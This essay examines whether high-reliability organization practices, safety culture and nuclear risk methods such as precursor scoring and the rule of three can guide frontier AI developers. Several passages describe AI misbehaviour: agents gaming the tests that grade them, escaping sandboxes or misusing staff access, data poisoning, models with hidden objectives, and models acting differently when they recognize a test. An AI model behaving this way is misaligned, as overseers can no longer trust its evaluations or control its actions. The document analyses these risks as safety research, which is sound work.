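# High-reliability practice and safety culture as models for frontier AI developers

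## High-reliability organizations, safety culture and frontier AI developers

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs hazardous technology for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect from the hazards. The usual examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and well-run nuclear power stations. Safety culture, a related idea from the nuclear industry, means the shared attitudes and habits that give safety the priority it warrants. Many people who write about AI risk now hold up both as models for frontier AI developers ("labs" for short), which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models.

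The practices proposed for AI developers are mostly specific. Staff report near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not. An independent technical authority inside the company, rather than the project manager, decides whether anyone may waive a safety requirement. Operators get permission before they switch something on. Peers inspect one another's plants, as US nuclear operators do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). These practices developed around reactors, runways and flight decks. Frontier developers make a very different product, and some stages of its development are hazardous before any customer sees it.

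### What the Berkeley group observed

In the mid-1980s three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, began to study organizations that could easily have had disasters but had not. The organization theorist Karl Weick soon joined them. A series of catastrophes with organizational causes, including the 1984 Union Carbide disaster at Bhopal, had prompted the work, but Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the group chose to start by studying success. The sociologist Charles Perrow had just published the opposing view, normal accident theory. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarizes the theory as holding that some accidents are unavoidable in any system whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part passes quickly to the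 next.

The group chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility. At the utility, the group studied power grid management and later the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes aircraft carriers that lose half their officers every year and nearly the whole crew about every forty months, and that have no written account of how the whole operation fits together. A carrier is formally a steep hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck has the duty, not just the right, to stop everything when he sees a danger, without asking a superior first. Officers may criticize his judgment later, but they do not punish him for a false alarm, and they often congratulate him in public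 when he was right.

Much of the remaining reliability comes from cross-checking. To catch a landing aircraft, the crew must set four separate engines for its weight and speed, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening on the radio net for a wrong number. By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had completed 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that cost an aircraft. However, according to the article's notes, experienced hands guessed that the whole fleet had seen six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years, and nobody documented errors that were corrected in time because they did not count as reportable. For this task, at least, one of the model HROs was not keeping the near-miss records that people now recommend by citing its example.

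Reliability on the carriers was also easily eroded. A budget cut took two weeks from one ship's training period, and the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They coped, but the researchers judged the risk to people and equipment visibly higher, and noted that the Navy is slow to admit that a unit is not ready. Civil air traffic controllers have far more margin for error. Their fixed rules, such as five-mile spacing between aircraft, err broadly on the side of safety, and relatively few controllers leave the job.

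La Porte and Thomas (1993), in *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement*, drew on more than 100 person-days of observation over six months at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Members of the radiation protection unit could, and were supposed to, halt refuelling when they saw a dangerous practice, even though each reactor earned about $2.4 million a day at full power. Surprisingly, a senior manager in that unit said he gave arriving federal inspectors a list of the plant's four or five worst problems and invited them to check whether the remedies were working. La Porte and Thomas do not present the plant as typical, since it belonged to one of some 70 nuclear utilities and they studied no other.

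Rochlin later drew up criteria for HROs, which Roberts lists. The organization must deliver full service and stay reliable or lose permission to operate. It cannot trade a little safety for a little more output. It avoids learning by trial and error, because the first error might end the enterprise. It has to manage its technology in real time, and outsiders notice and criticize a lapse almost at once. Several of these criteria describe outside pressure on the organization more than its internal practices.

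Most HRO research picks organizations that already look reliable and then studies what they do, a weakness Roberts concedes. Without a matched set of organizations that did the same things and failed anyway, researchers cannot tell how much the practices contributed. Researchers also disagree on a definition, and Roberts complains that "HRO" has become a marketing label. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World* reports a gap between HRO theory and practice in air traffic control, one of the founding examples. HROs also have accidents, and Weick (2007) says only that they have "fewer than their fair share" of major incidents.

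### The five principles

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed the field's observations into five principles. *Organizing for High Reliability*, The Field Guide's online summary of their paper, explains that they were less interested in organization charts than in what people do from moment to moment to keep small errors from adding up. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich restated the principles for an AI audience and added practices. The list below draws on both accounts, and its three middle items come from Dietterich.

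- *Preoccupation with failure* is the habit of treating every small error or anomaly as a possible sign of a larger fault, and a long quiet spell as a reason to look harder. A practice that goes with it is rewarding people who report their own mistakes. One sailor received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, although his report grounded all the aircraft.
- *Reluctance to simplify* means keeping more than one explanation of an event alive. HROs hold frequent adversarial reviews, in which colleagues try to break the accepted account.
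- *Sensitivity to operations* means that somebody always knows what the system is doing now. A small group continually checks whether the behavior it sees follows from the known inputs or whether something else is at work.
- *Commitment to resilience* starts from the assumption that some surprises will get past every plan. Teams therefore rehearse improvisation, including the quick assembly of a group for a problem nobody has met before.
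- *Deference to expertise* moves a decision to whoever knows most about it, whatever that person's rank. The deckhand who can stop flight operations is the standard example. The 1999 paper called this principle "underspecification of structures"; the present name came later.

An HRO can defer to expertise and still have bosses. According to Roberts, routine decisions follow the hierarchy, but authority moves to the experts when the tempo rises or an emergency begins.

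### Safety culture

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its report on the Chernobyl reactor accident. People in the nuclear industry then used the term for several years without agreeing on its meaning. The group defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known in the industry as INSAG-4, as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organizations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". By 2016 the IAEA had widened the definition from nuclear plant safety to protection and safety in general. The current wording, which ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces, is therefore not specific to reactors.

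INSAG-4 divides safety culture into a framework provided by management and the response of staff at every level. The framework includes a public statement that safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary, clear lines of responsibility, enough staff to work without undue haste, and internal units that monitor safety and report at a senior level. The response includes a questioning attitude and a sense of personal accountability. INSAG-4 says that good practices are not enough if people apply them mechanically. The advisory group expected every organization that read the report to answer, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long appendix of questions for self-examination.

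Safety culture and high reliability are different things, though writers often conflate them. Safety culture refers to the priorities that people in an organization share, while high reliability refers to a record of performance and the practices that researchers credit for it. A nuclear plant could have an excellent safety culture on the day it opens, before it has any record, and a plant that has run for twenty years without an accident may have let its priorities slip and been lucky. Frontier developers have existed for only a short time, and their technology changes from year to year. A developer can plausibly claim to have a safety culture or to follow HRO practices, but neither amounts to the long record that the Berkeley group used to choose its cases.

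### How a frontier developer makes a model

Dietterich applied HRO research to organizations that use AI systems. He argued that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it cannot achieve high reliability. His example was face recognition in police work. In 15 deployments, the South Wales police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms. A police force can handle false alarms in an office, where a person can check each one, but an officer confronting an armed suspect cannot. With frontier models, the hazard begins earlier, inside the company that makes them.

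A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. In the first stage of development, called pretraining, the developer gathers an enormous body of text, code and images. An algorithm running on many thousands of chips then adjusts the weights over weeks or months until the network is good at predicting what comes next in that material. Engineers can roughly forecast how good the predictions will be, but they are much worse at forecasting which skills the model will gain, so they learn what it can do largely by testing it. Harm is already possible at this stage, because an outsider can plant material in the training data that later produces bad behavior, and a thief can copy the weights and keep the model permanently.

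The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program, a person or another model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. In many of these tasks the model works as an agent, carrying out a long series of steps on its own with tools such as a command line or a web browser. The model may learn to get a high score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the test that grades its code, and this habit may persist after training. An agent can also do damage during training. Developers run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but if the sandbox has a gap, the agent can reach real systems outside it.

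During and after training, staff test whether the model can break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon or carry out AI research with little human help. They also look for deception and other unwanted conduct. To find the full extent of a dangerous skill, evaluators often remove the refusals and filters that will restrain the public version. In a cyber evaluation, they then have this less restrained model attack a test target, and they rely heavily on the sandbox to keep the attack away from real ones. Evaluations can also miss a capability without anyone noticing, and everyone who makes a later decision then relies on the mistaken result.

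Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Employees use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. An agent with an employee's access can delete data, leak secrets or introduce a flaw in code that safeguards depend on, and an employee can misuse the model as an outsider might. The public may not know that the model is in use.

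A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can offer the model as a service, which lets it filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw access, or it can publish the weights, which it cannot recall. After either kind of release, criminals can use the model, ordinary users can trust it too much, and a single fault can affect millions of people at once.

In practice, the stages overlap. Developers evaluate partly trained models, use them internally while training continues, and train released models further. A nuclear plant recognizably begins operating when somebody loads the fuel and starts the reactor, but a model has no equivalent moment, so anyone who proposes requiring permission before operation for AI has to specify what counts as operation.

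### Safety frameworks

The developers' main answer to these hazards is the safety framework, a published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They differ in detail but work in much the same way. Each company names the harms that worry it most, usually including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and describes the level of capability at which each would become serious. It commits to testing its models against those levels. If a model reaches one, the company is supposed to have protections in place before it goes further, such as tighter security around the weights or filters on what users can ask.

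How much a framework covers depends on whether its safeguards apply during training and internal deployment or only at release. Safeguards that apply only at release would not stop an agent from escaping a sandbox during training or misusing an employee's access during internal deployment. It also matters who controls the framework. Unless a law or contract provides otherwise, the developer sets the thresholds, runs or commissions the tests, judges the results and can amend the policy afterwards.

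The IAEA divides safety culture into what management provides and how staff respond to it. An AI developer's safety framework belongs to the first part. It can require a team to test a model before release, but whether the engineer running the test mentions an odd result that no threshold covers depends on the second part.

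## The case for copying hazardous industries, premise by premise

Writers who want AI developers to work more like carrier crews or nuclear operators seldom set out their whole argument. It needs five premises:

1. A frontier developer's failures could be catastrophic.
2. Catastrophes in complex technology usually have organizational causes.
3. HRO practices cause reliability and do not merely accompany it.
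4. The practices can be moved to AI developers.
5. Developers lack them now.

If all five premises hold, developers should adopt the practices. The argument depends most on the premise that the practices cause the reliability, and that premise has the weakest evidence.

### Who argued what

Dietterich made an early version of the case in 2018, for organizations that use AI. He took his example from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. After the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake, the US Navy adopted HRO practices on ships with the same automated defence system, Aegis. Scharre suggested that only an HRO could safely deploy autonomous weapons, and Dietterich extended the point to high-risk AI in general. He also wanted AI systems to monitor the people around them for complacency and hubris, and to have the power to halt operations.

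Raymond Arnold, who works on the discussion forum LessWrong, asked the same question about AI companies in *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* (2022), which he called rough notes from a shallow dive. In a follow-up in March 2023, he argued that an AI company's leaders have to make this kind of reliability one of their top three priorities, because in his experience anything lower gets dropped.

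Also in 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed specific practices to borrow, including a chief risk officer, an internal audit team that reports to the board, and a rule that a company must make a positive case for a model's safety before training it. They did not expect HRO practices to be enough for AI. Manheim argues in *Safety culture for AI is important but isn't going to be easy* that audits and standards turn into box-ticking where nobody cares about safety, and lists reasons why AI companies will struggle to build a culture where people do care. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on Chernobyl, Challenger and other disasters to recommend many of the same practices, but warn against treating culture as a component that a company can install.

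### Catastrophic failure

The argument assumes that some failures would be so harmful that a developer could not acceptably learn to prevent them by trial and error. Readers can accept the argument without accepting the claim that AI might end humanity. Kroll and colleagues reject that claim as a distraction from harms already under way, and still reach similar recommendations about organizations.

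Where failures do little harm, HRO habits mostly waste time. Arnold says this of his own employer, whose staff once broke LessWrong's front page with buggy code. He found this embarrassing, but not a reason to adopt the practices of a nuclear plant. He thinks the same team would have to change its culture significantly if it decided to build highly capable AI.

Small slips at a developer can already have large effects on a model. Hendrycks and co-authors describe how OpenAI researchers cleaning up their code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a model. Training continued overnight without anyone stopping it, and pushed the model toward hateful and sexually explicit text. The mistake did little harm because the model had limited capabilities, but the same mistake with an agent that can break into computer networks could do a great deal. This premise therefore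 gets stronger as models become more capable.

### Organizational causes

Silicon Valley Bank is a good example of an organizational failure, because it had the technical knowledge it needed but also had incentives to ignore it. Its risk department ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would sharply reduce the value of the bank's bonds. According to Kroll and colleagues, the department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

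Nearly everyone cites Chernobyl, though for different reasons. Hendrycks and co-authors use it, along with a 1979 anthrax leak from a Soviet military laboratory that killed at least 66 people, to argue that disasters happen even without competition. Kroll and colleagues point out that the plant was still under heavy pressure. The Politburo wanted reactors built faster, and managers postponed the fatal safety test until late at night so that nearby factories could meet their quarterly quotas. Both accounts can be right, since a state monopoly can face production pressure without competitors. Ending the commercial race between AI developers would therefore not remove the problem.

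However, investigators usually study organizations after they fail. They find haste, ignored warnings and bad incentives, but they would probably find the same at many organizations that never had a disaster. Kroll and colleagues themselves say that the preconditions of disaster are widespread in information technology. If so, these conditions may contribute to accidents but poorly predict which company will have one.

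Neural networks may also have flaws that nobody in the organization knows about, whereas in most of the famous disasters somebody knew about the hazard. KataGo plays Go far better than any human, yet researchers found a flaw that let amateurs beat it consistently. A reporting system could not have revealed this flaw before anyone knew about it, although a habit of deliberately looking for failures might have found it sooner.

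### Do the practices cause the reliability?

Roberts once proposed counting how many times an organization could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the count was in the tens of thousands. This is a strange test, because an organization with five disasters in 100,000 dangerous operations passes it easily. In 1993 Rochlin conceded that no truly objective measure was possible, and said that these organizations stood out for how effectively they managed risky technology rather than for their accident rate.

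The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objects that researchers never defined HROs by a measured accident rate. This objection is serious because if an organization earns the label by how it manages hazards, we learn very little from finding that HROs manage hazards that way.

According to Bourrier (2011), the Berkeley researchers decided at the outset that an organization was an HRO by matching it to a list of characteristics. She also complains that people now apply the term to any organization that poses some risk to the public, although many of these do not work under a strict requirement never to fail. A developer that releases models knowing they will sometimes misbehave would not meet the original standard either. Johnston, in *What do we really know about HROs*, adds that the early studies covered their organizations at a single moment and did not explain how they had become reliable. A company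 hoping to become reliable needs that explanation.

Studying only successes is a problem because it can't show which habits prevent accidents. Suppose a hundred identical plants each have a 1% chance of a severe accident every year. After twenty years, about 82 of them will have a clean record through luck alone. A researcher who visits only those 82 will find that they share certain habits, but won't see that the other 18 share them too.

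A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. Twenty years without an accident are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk as high as 14%. The *Enterprise*'s quarter of a million landings are much stronger evidence about how well its crew set the arresting engines. An AI developer's worst failure is more like a reactor accident than a bad landing, so a few years without one would be weak evidence that the developer is safe.

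The idea has spread despite these doubts. Seligmann describes an official review of fatal accidents in Queensland's mines and quarries that urged mining companies to become HROs. HSE's *High reliability organisations*, a literature review published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, reports that some major-hazard companies have been trying to do the same. These attempts could provide better evidence than the original studies because researchers can compare an organization before and after it tries to change.

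Arnold found one such comparison. Genesis Health System, a hospital group in Iowa, reported that serious safety events fell to zero over nine years after it adopted a set of HRO measures. Arnold was openly sceptical. The count depended on staff reporting an event, on a specialist referring it for investigation, and on what the hospitals considered the normal standard of care. Better reporting should have pushed the number up, so the fall is hard to dismiss entirely. But this is one organization's account of its own success, and it adopted the measures together, so nobody can tell which of them worked.

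A reader of Manheim's post raised another weakness of before-and-after comparisons, in discussing the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. Industries usually reform after an unusually bad accident, and an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a better one even without reform.

The best reply to these objections is to defend individual practices rather than HROs as a whole, since some practices have support of their own. Kroll and colleagues cite research showing that team training can improve safety substantially when it helps junior staff overcome hierarchy and gives the whole team a shared understanding of what the system is doing. The case for confidential reporting, which aviation and medicine both use, depends even less on theory. A mechanic who can report a fault without risking his job gives his employer information it would otherwise lack, which is useful whether or not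 the employer is an HRO.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which checks work on submarine hulls, is another candidate. According to Kroll and colleagues, the only submarine the program has lost to an accident is the *Scorpion*, and the Navy had cut safety-critical work from that boat's overhaul to return it to service sooner. One loss is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the view that the checks matter.

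Other practices do worse, such as appointing someone to argue the opposite case. In experiments, this has had limited effect when the dissent was insincere or colleagues saw it as a formality, so a developer that appoints an official critic may gain very little.

### Moving the practices to AI developers

Even a practice that works on an aircraft carrier may not work in an AI laboratory. Kroll and colleagues say that engineers tend to think of culture as something like an operating system that they can install and expect to run. A safety culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but that decision will stand only if the organization has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. If a developer copies the rule that anyone may stop a training run but has not made that agreement, the first expensive stop will turn into an argument about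 whether the rule applies.

Being in a careful industry doesn't guarantee that a company will be careful either. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that Boeing's culture encouraged irresponsible decisions and unsafe designs, although aviation as a whole is known for its safety culture.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the HRO researchers' conclusions have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. Leveson instead proposes deriving each control from an explicit model of the system and continuing to check it against that model. Otherwise, an extra control may only add complexity. Kroll and colleagues adopt the same approach. Building such a model is hard for AI developers, who can model their own approval procedures fairly well but understand the networks they train far less.

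The technology industry has at least one encouraging precedent in site reliability engineering, which Google helped to develop. This practice sets limits on how unreliable an online service may be, and engineers can delay new features when a service exceeds its limit. Executives can usually overrule them, but companies customarily discourage this by requiring a written review afterwards. Software companies can evidently accept a rule that slows them down, but they have their own reason to keep this one, because outages lose them customers. A rule against a dangerous training run mainly protects other people, and Kroll and colleagues expect that the pressure to keep such a rule will have to come from outside, for instance from regulators.

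Four differences between AI developers and the classic HROs could each prevent a transfer:

- *Research culture.* A carrier crew repeats much the same task and soon learns when it has made a mistake. Arnold thinks AI research lacks such quick feedback, and suspects that the design of new aircraft would be a closer comparison than flying them. Manheim adds that AI inherited its norms partly from academia, where few people consider the risks of their own work.
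- *Rapid iteration.* Checklists and drills suit hazards that people already know. If each new model brings different hazards, staff cannot rely on last year's routine, and Manheim doubts that routines can sustain a safety culture in AI as they do elsewhere.
- *Competition.* An AI developer that stops for a safety problem may lose customers, investors and researchers to a rival that does not. Manheim contrasts this with airlines and nuclear operators, which he says understand that everything stops when safety is in question.
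- *No accident record.* Pilots say that their checklists are written in blood. AI developers have no catastrophe of their own to study, and the people most likely to suffer from one are mostly outside the company.

Time may be a further obstacle. Arnold estimated from the Genesis hospitals that changing a culture takes about eight years. He compared this with a forecast by Google DeepMind's Shane Legg, who saw a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work) by 2030. At that pace, a developer that began in March 2023, when Arnold wrote, would finish in 2031. Arnold later said that he assumed the hospitals' graph was exaggerated and confused, and that he meant it only to suggest a lower bound. One hospital group is weak evidence even for that, but he was surely right that a company cannot wait until its models are dangerous and then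 change its habits in a month.

### What developers lack

The evidence that developers lack these practices is rather general. Kroll and colleagues list safety reviews without veto power, staff targets that reward releases, and product cycles that leave little time to fix problems. Manheim, like Hendrycks and colleagues, says that companies often hire people who care little about safety. None of them backs these claims with a systematic comparison of the leading developers' internal practices.

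The answer also depends on what counts as having a practice. Developers already do red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and they publish safety frameworks. Kroll and colleagues ask what use an audit is if executives routinely release products that fail it. By that standard, a practice counts only if it can change a decision, and the most useful evidence would be that it had delayed a release or stopped a training run.

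### If the practices explain only part of the record

Even if HRO practices account for only some of these organizations' good record, and luck, selection and outside pressure account for the rest, the case for the less burdensome practices still holds. If a confidential reporting channel has a one-in-three chance of cutting the yearly risk of catastrophe by a tenth, the expected cut is about 3%, which justifies such a small burden. A long wait for permission before every training run is a much larger burden, and its advocates need evidence about that practice in particular, beyond the reputation of aircraft carriers.

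However, the practices would give much less reassurance. A developer could not cite its reporting channel and stop rule as proof that it can safely train a more dangerous model, because nobody knows how much such practices contributed to the Navy's safety. Similarly, no one can yet tell in advance whether a developer meets Dietterich's condition that AI belongs only in organizations that maintain high reliability.

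## Staying alert to failure when the worst failure has never happened

Preoccupation with failure is easiest for people who see many failures. On an aircraft carrier, the crew can correct many wrong engine settings before one causes the loss of an aircraft. AI developers also see plenty of failures, such as agents that cheat on coding tests, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody knows which of these small failures could lead to one. A developer that investigated all of them equally would never finish, but waiting for a catastrophe to show which ones matter would mean learning too late to prevent it.

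### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that every release of a model carries the same probability *p* of catastrophe, and that releases are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* releases without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

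The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. After *n* independent trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

After 60 releases without a catastrophe, AI developers could claim only that the risk is below about 5% per release. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, they would need 30,000 such releases. The true risk may be far lower. But if it were 1% per release, which is a terrible risk to run repeatedly, there would still be about a 55% chance of getting through 60 releases without a catastrophe.

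Other industries set safety targets that are too strict to verify through operating experience alone. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites the airliner design target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, confirming that rate from experience would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure. Navaie offers the figure only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable accident statistics, no agreed list of failure modes and no stable conditions in which to collect data.

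Even the 5% bound is too low, because the rule of three assumes that every trial carries the same risk, and each new model is more capable than the last. Suppose that only the last five of the 60 models could hack well enough to cause a particular disaster. The other 55 releases then don't count as trials for that disaster, and five trials without one give a bound of about 45%. If the next model is the first with the necessary skill, the record provides no evidence about its risk of causing that disaster. The rule also assumes that trials are independent, but developers reuse training methods and safeguards, so one hidden flaw could affect several models.

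Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX. According to Kroll and colleagues, the company argued to regulators that a new subsystem was safe because it had worked on a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

Williams and Yampolskiy describe a theory that good safety records can also make organizations complacent, so that they gradually drift from their own procedures. They mention a parallel in early adaptive controllers. During a long stable spell, such a controller received too little varied input to keep its settings correct, so the settings drifted and the system suddenly began to oscillate.

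### Learning from less than one event

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organizations learn when they have very few past events to study. One strategy is to examine each event in more detail and from more points of view. Another is to simulate experience by studying events that nearly happened or working through hypothetical ones. March and colleagues recognized that both can leave an organization with an interpretation it has little reason to think correct. For example, when two aircraft narrowly miss each other, one person can conclude that the danger is real and another that the safeguards work.

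In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began an unusually ambitious simulation of this sort. About 60 people, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, spent three years and some $4 million estimating the risk of reactor accidents. The commission's successor as regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually known as WASH-1400. The study explains that the risks "had to be estimated, rather than measured", because American reactors of the type studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without any fuel melting. By the rule of three, that record showed only that the risk of a meltdown was below 1.5% per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors expected by about 1980, a risk of 1.5% would have meant three meltdowns every two years.

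The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from a failed safety system to the broken parts and human errors that could have caused the failure. If engineers can estimate how often each part fails, they can combine these estimates into a probability for an accident that has never happened.

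Critics attacked the study's risk estimates. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by NRC historian Thomas Wellock, says officials wanted to convince the public that reactors were safe, and that the study's summary presented its low probabilities with far more assurance than the data allowed. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. The committee praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible" and criticized the summary's "soothing tones", and the NRC disavowed the summary. Lewis said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that he had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. A more favourable review, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the estimated risk was probably 12 times too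 high, but still found the error bars too small by a factor of 13.

Two months after the NRC's disavowal, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both occurred in the accident. The study was therefore much more useful for identifying how accidents could happen than for estimating their odds. AI developers should probably expect the same of their own risk assessments, particularly those meant to reassure the public.

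### Scoring events by how close they came

The Lewis committee had also urged the NRC to analyse precursors, which are events that complete part of a known path to a severe accident. The NRC set up a programme to do so after Three Mile Island, and its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant operators must report certain faults and emergency shutdowns, and reviewers discard about 85% of these reports as unimportant. For each event that survives further review, an analyst takes the plant's risk model, marks which equipment failed, and recalculates the probability of core damage, meaning serious overheating of the fuel. Equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing, so the recalculated probability can be high even if the event ended harmlessly.

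A lasting fault scores higher the longer it lasts. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) gives the formula 1 − e^(−F × T), where *F* is the yearly frequency of core damage while the fault persists and *T* is its duration in years. If a broken generator raises that frequency to 4 in 100,000 for three months, the probability over the period is about 1 in 100,000. For such faults, the NRC counts only the increase over the plant's normal risk. It calls anything above roughly 1 in a million a precursor and anything from 1 in 1,000 upwards a significant precursor. These are some of its scores:

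| Plant and date | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry, March 1975 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a fire, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling | 40% |
| Rancho Seco, March 1978 | An instrument failure cut off the main feedwater, and false readings delayed the operators' response | 30% |
| Davis-Besse, December 1977 | A test found both emergency feedwater pumps inoperable | 3% |
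| Davis-Besse, February 2002 | Leaking nozzles had degraded the head of the reactor vessel, and other safety equipment was also doubtful | 0.6% |
| Davis-Besse, September 1977 | A relief valve opened nine times and then stuck open | 0.1% |

The valve at Davis-Besse stuck 18 months before a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let coolant escape. The NRC had no scoring programme in 1977, so nobody scored the Davis-Besse event before the accident. A score might not have helped, because the NRC later scored more than 20 other events from before the accident at least as high. A regulator can use precursor analysis to pick out the dozens of events that deserve attention from among thousands, but not to predict which of those dozens will recur as a disaster.

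The programme needs a large supply of reports. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the first precursor study screened 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 events closely and found 169 precursors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) started from only 165 reports and ended with ten precursors, one of which came from an inspection finding because the plant had issued no report. In the decade to 2024 there were 74 precursors, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Simply counting incidents, as people tend to do with AI, would not have shown this concentration of risk.

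### What AI developers can study instead

Developers have several substitutes for a history of disasters, including dangerous-capability evaluations. A model that completes a harmful task in an evaluation, such as breaking into a network, has shown that it can do it. Failing the task is much weaker evidence that it can't, since the evaluators may have given the model poor tools or too little time, and somebody else may later find a better method. Even a success does not show how often the model would do such a thing in normal use. Navaie argues that the possible inputs to a general-purpose model are effectively unlimited, so no finite set of tests can establish its overall failure rate.

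Red-teaming is better than random testing at finding rare failures because testers go looking for them. Williams and Yampolskiy cite an experiment in which researchers chose disturbances to make a trained agent fail, and found failures that random disturbances would almost never have produced. Because testers seek out failures, red-teaming reveals little about how common a failure is. If a red team finds nothing, the model may be robust, or the team may not have been good enough to find its failures.

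Some researchers train models to misbehave on purpose, to see whether anyone can detect it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Because researchers can repeat this kind of experiment, they can use the rule of three to put an upper limit on how often auditors miss a fault. Auditors who found 60 planted faults out of 60 could claim to miss fewer than 5% of faults like those. They still would not know how often such faults arise in ordinary training, or whether the ones that do resemble the planted ones.

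A developer can test how its staff respond to an emergency by pretending that an agent has escaped its sandbox and timing how long they take to find someone with the authority to shut it down and complete the shutdown. The drill might show that the only engineer with the right password is on holiday. It cannot show how likely an escape is, and an announced drill doesn't test whether staff would notice that something had gone wrong, which may be the hardest part.

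Written accident scenarios are the easiest substitute for experience of a real accident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method associated with Leveson. The analyst maps what controls each part of the system, including people, teams and programs, and asks what could make each command unsafe. This can expose a missing safeguard before anything goes wrong, but it provides no evidence that the accident is likely. It also depends on imagination, and Kroll and colleagues warn that real systems can often do more than their designers allow for.

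Outsiders rarely check the results of safety research. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making models' goals and behaviour acceptable, and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team of its main claim. With only ten papers and one person coding them, the true share could be as high as 27.8%, but even then most papers would cite no such check.

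### Tests that a model can recognize

A diesel generator starts or fails to start in a monthly test for much the same reasons as in a blackout, so the NRC could treat the failed pump test at Davis-Besse as evidence about a real emergency. AI developers cannot assume that a model's behavior in a test has much the same causes as its behavior in real use.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one from a test and one from real use, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This matters because models can behave differently when they recognize a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues found that OpenAI's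 models took fewer covert actions when their written reasoning showed awareness of a test, and had evidence that the awareness itself caused the reduction. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, said that models were more commonly distinguishing tests from real use.

Part of the problem is sampling. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the example of a system that detects people on railway tracks. A claim that it works 99.9999% of the time holds only for the environment it is expected to operate in. If an AI model can tell tests from real use, the tests are a different environment from deployment, and a million passed tests may reveal very little about how the model will behave there.

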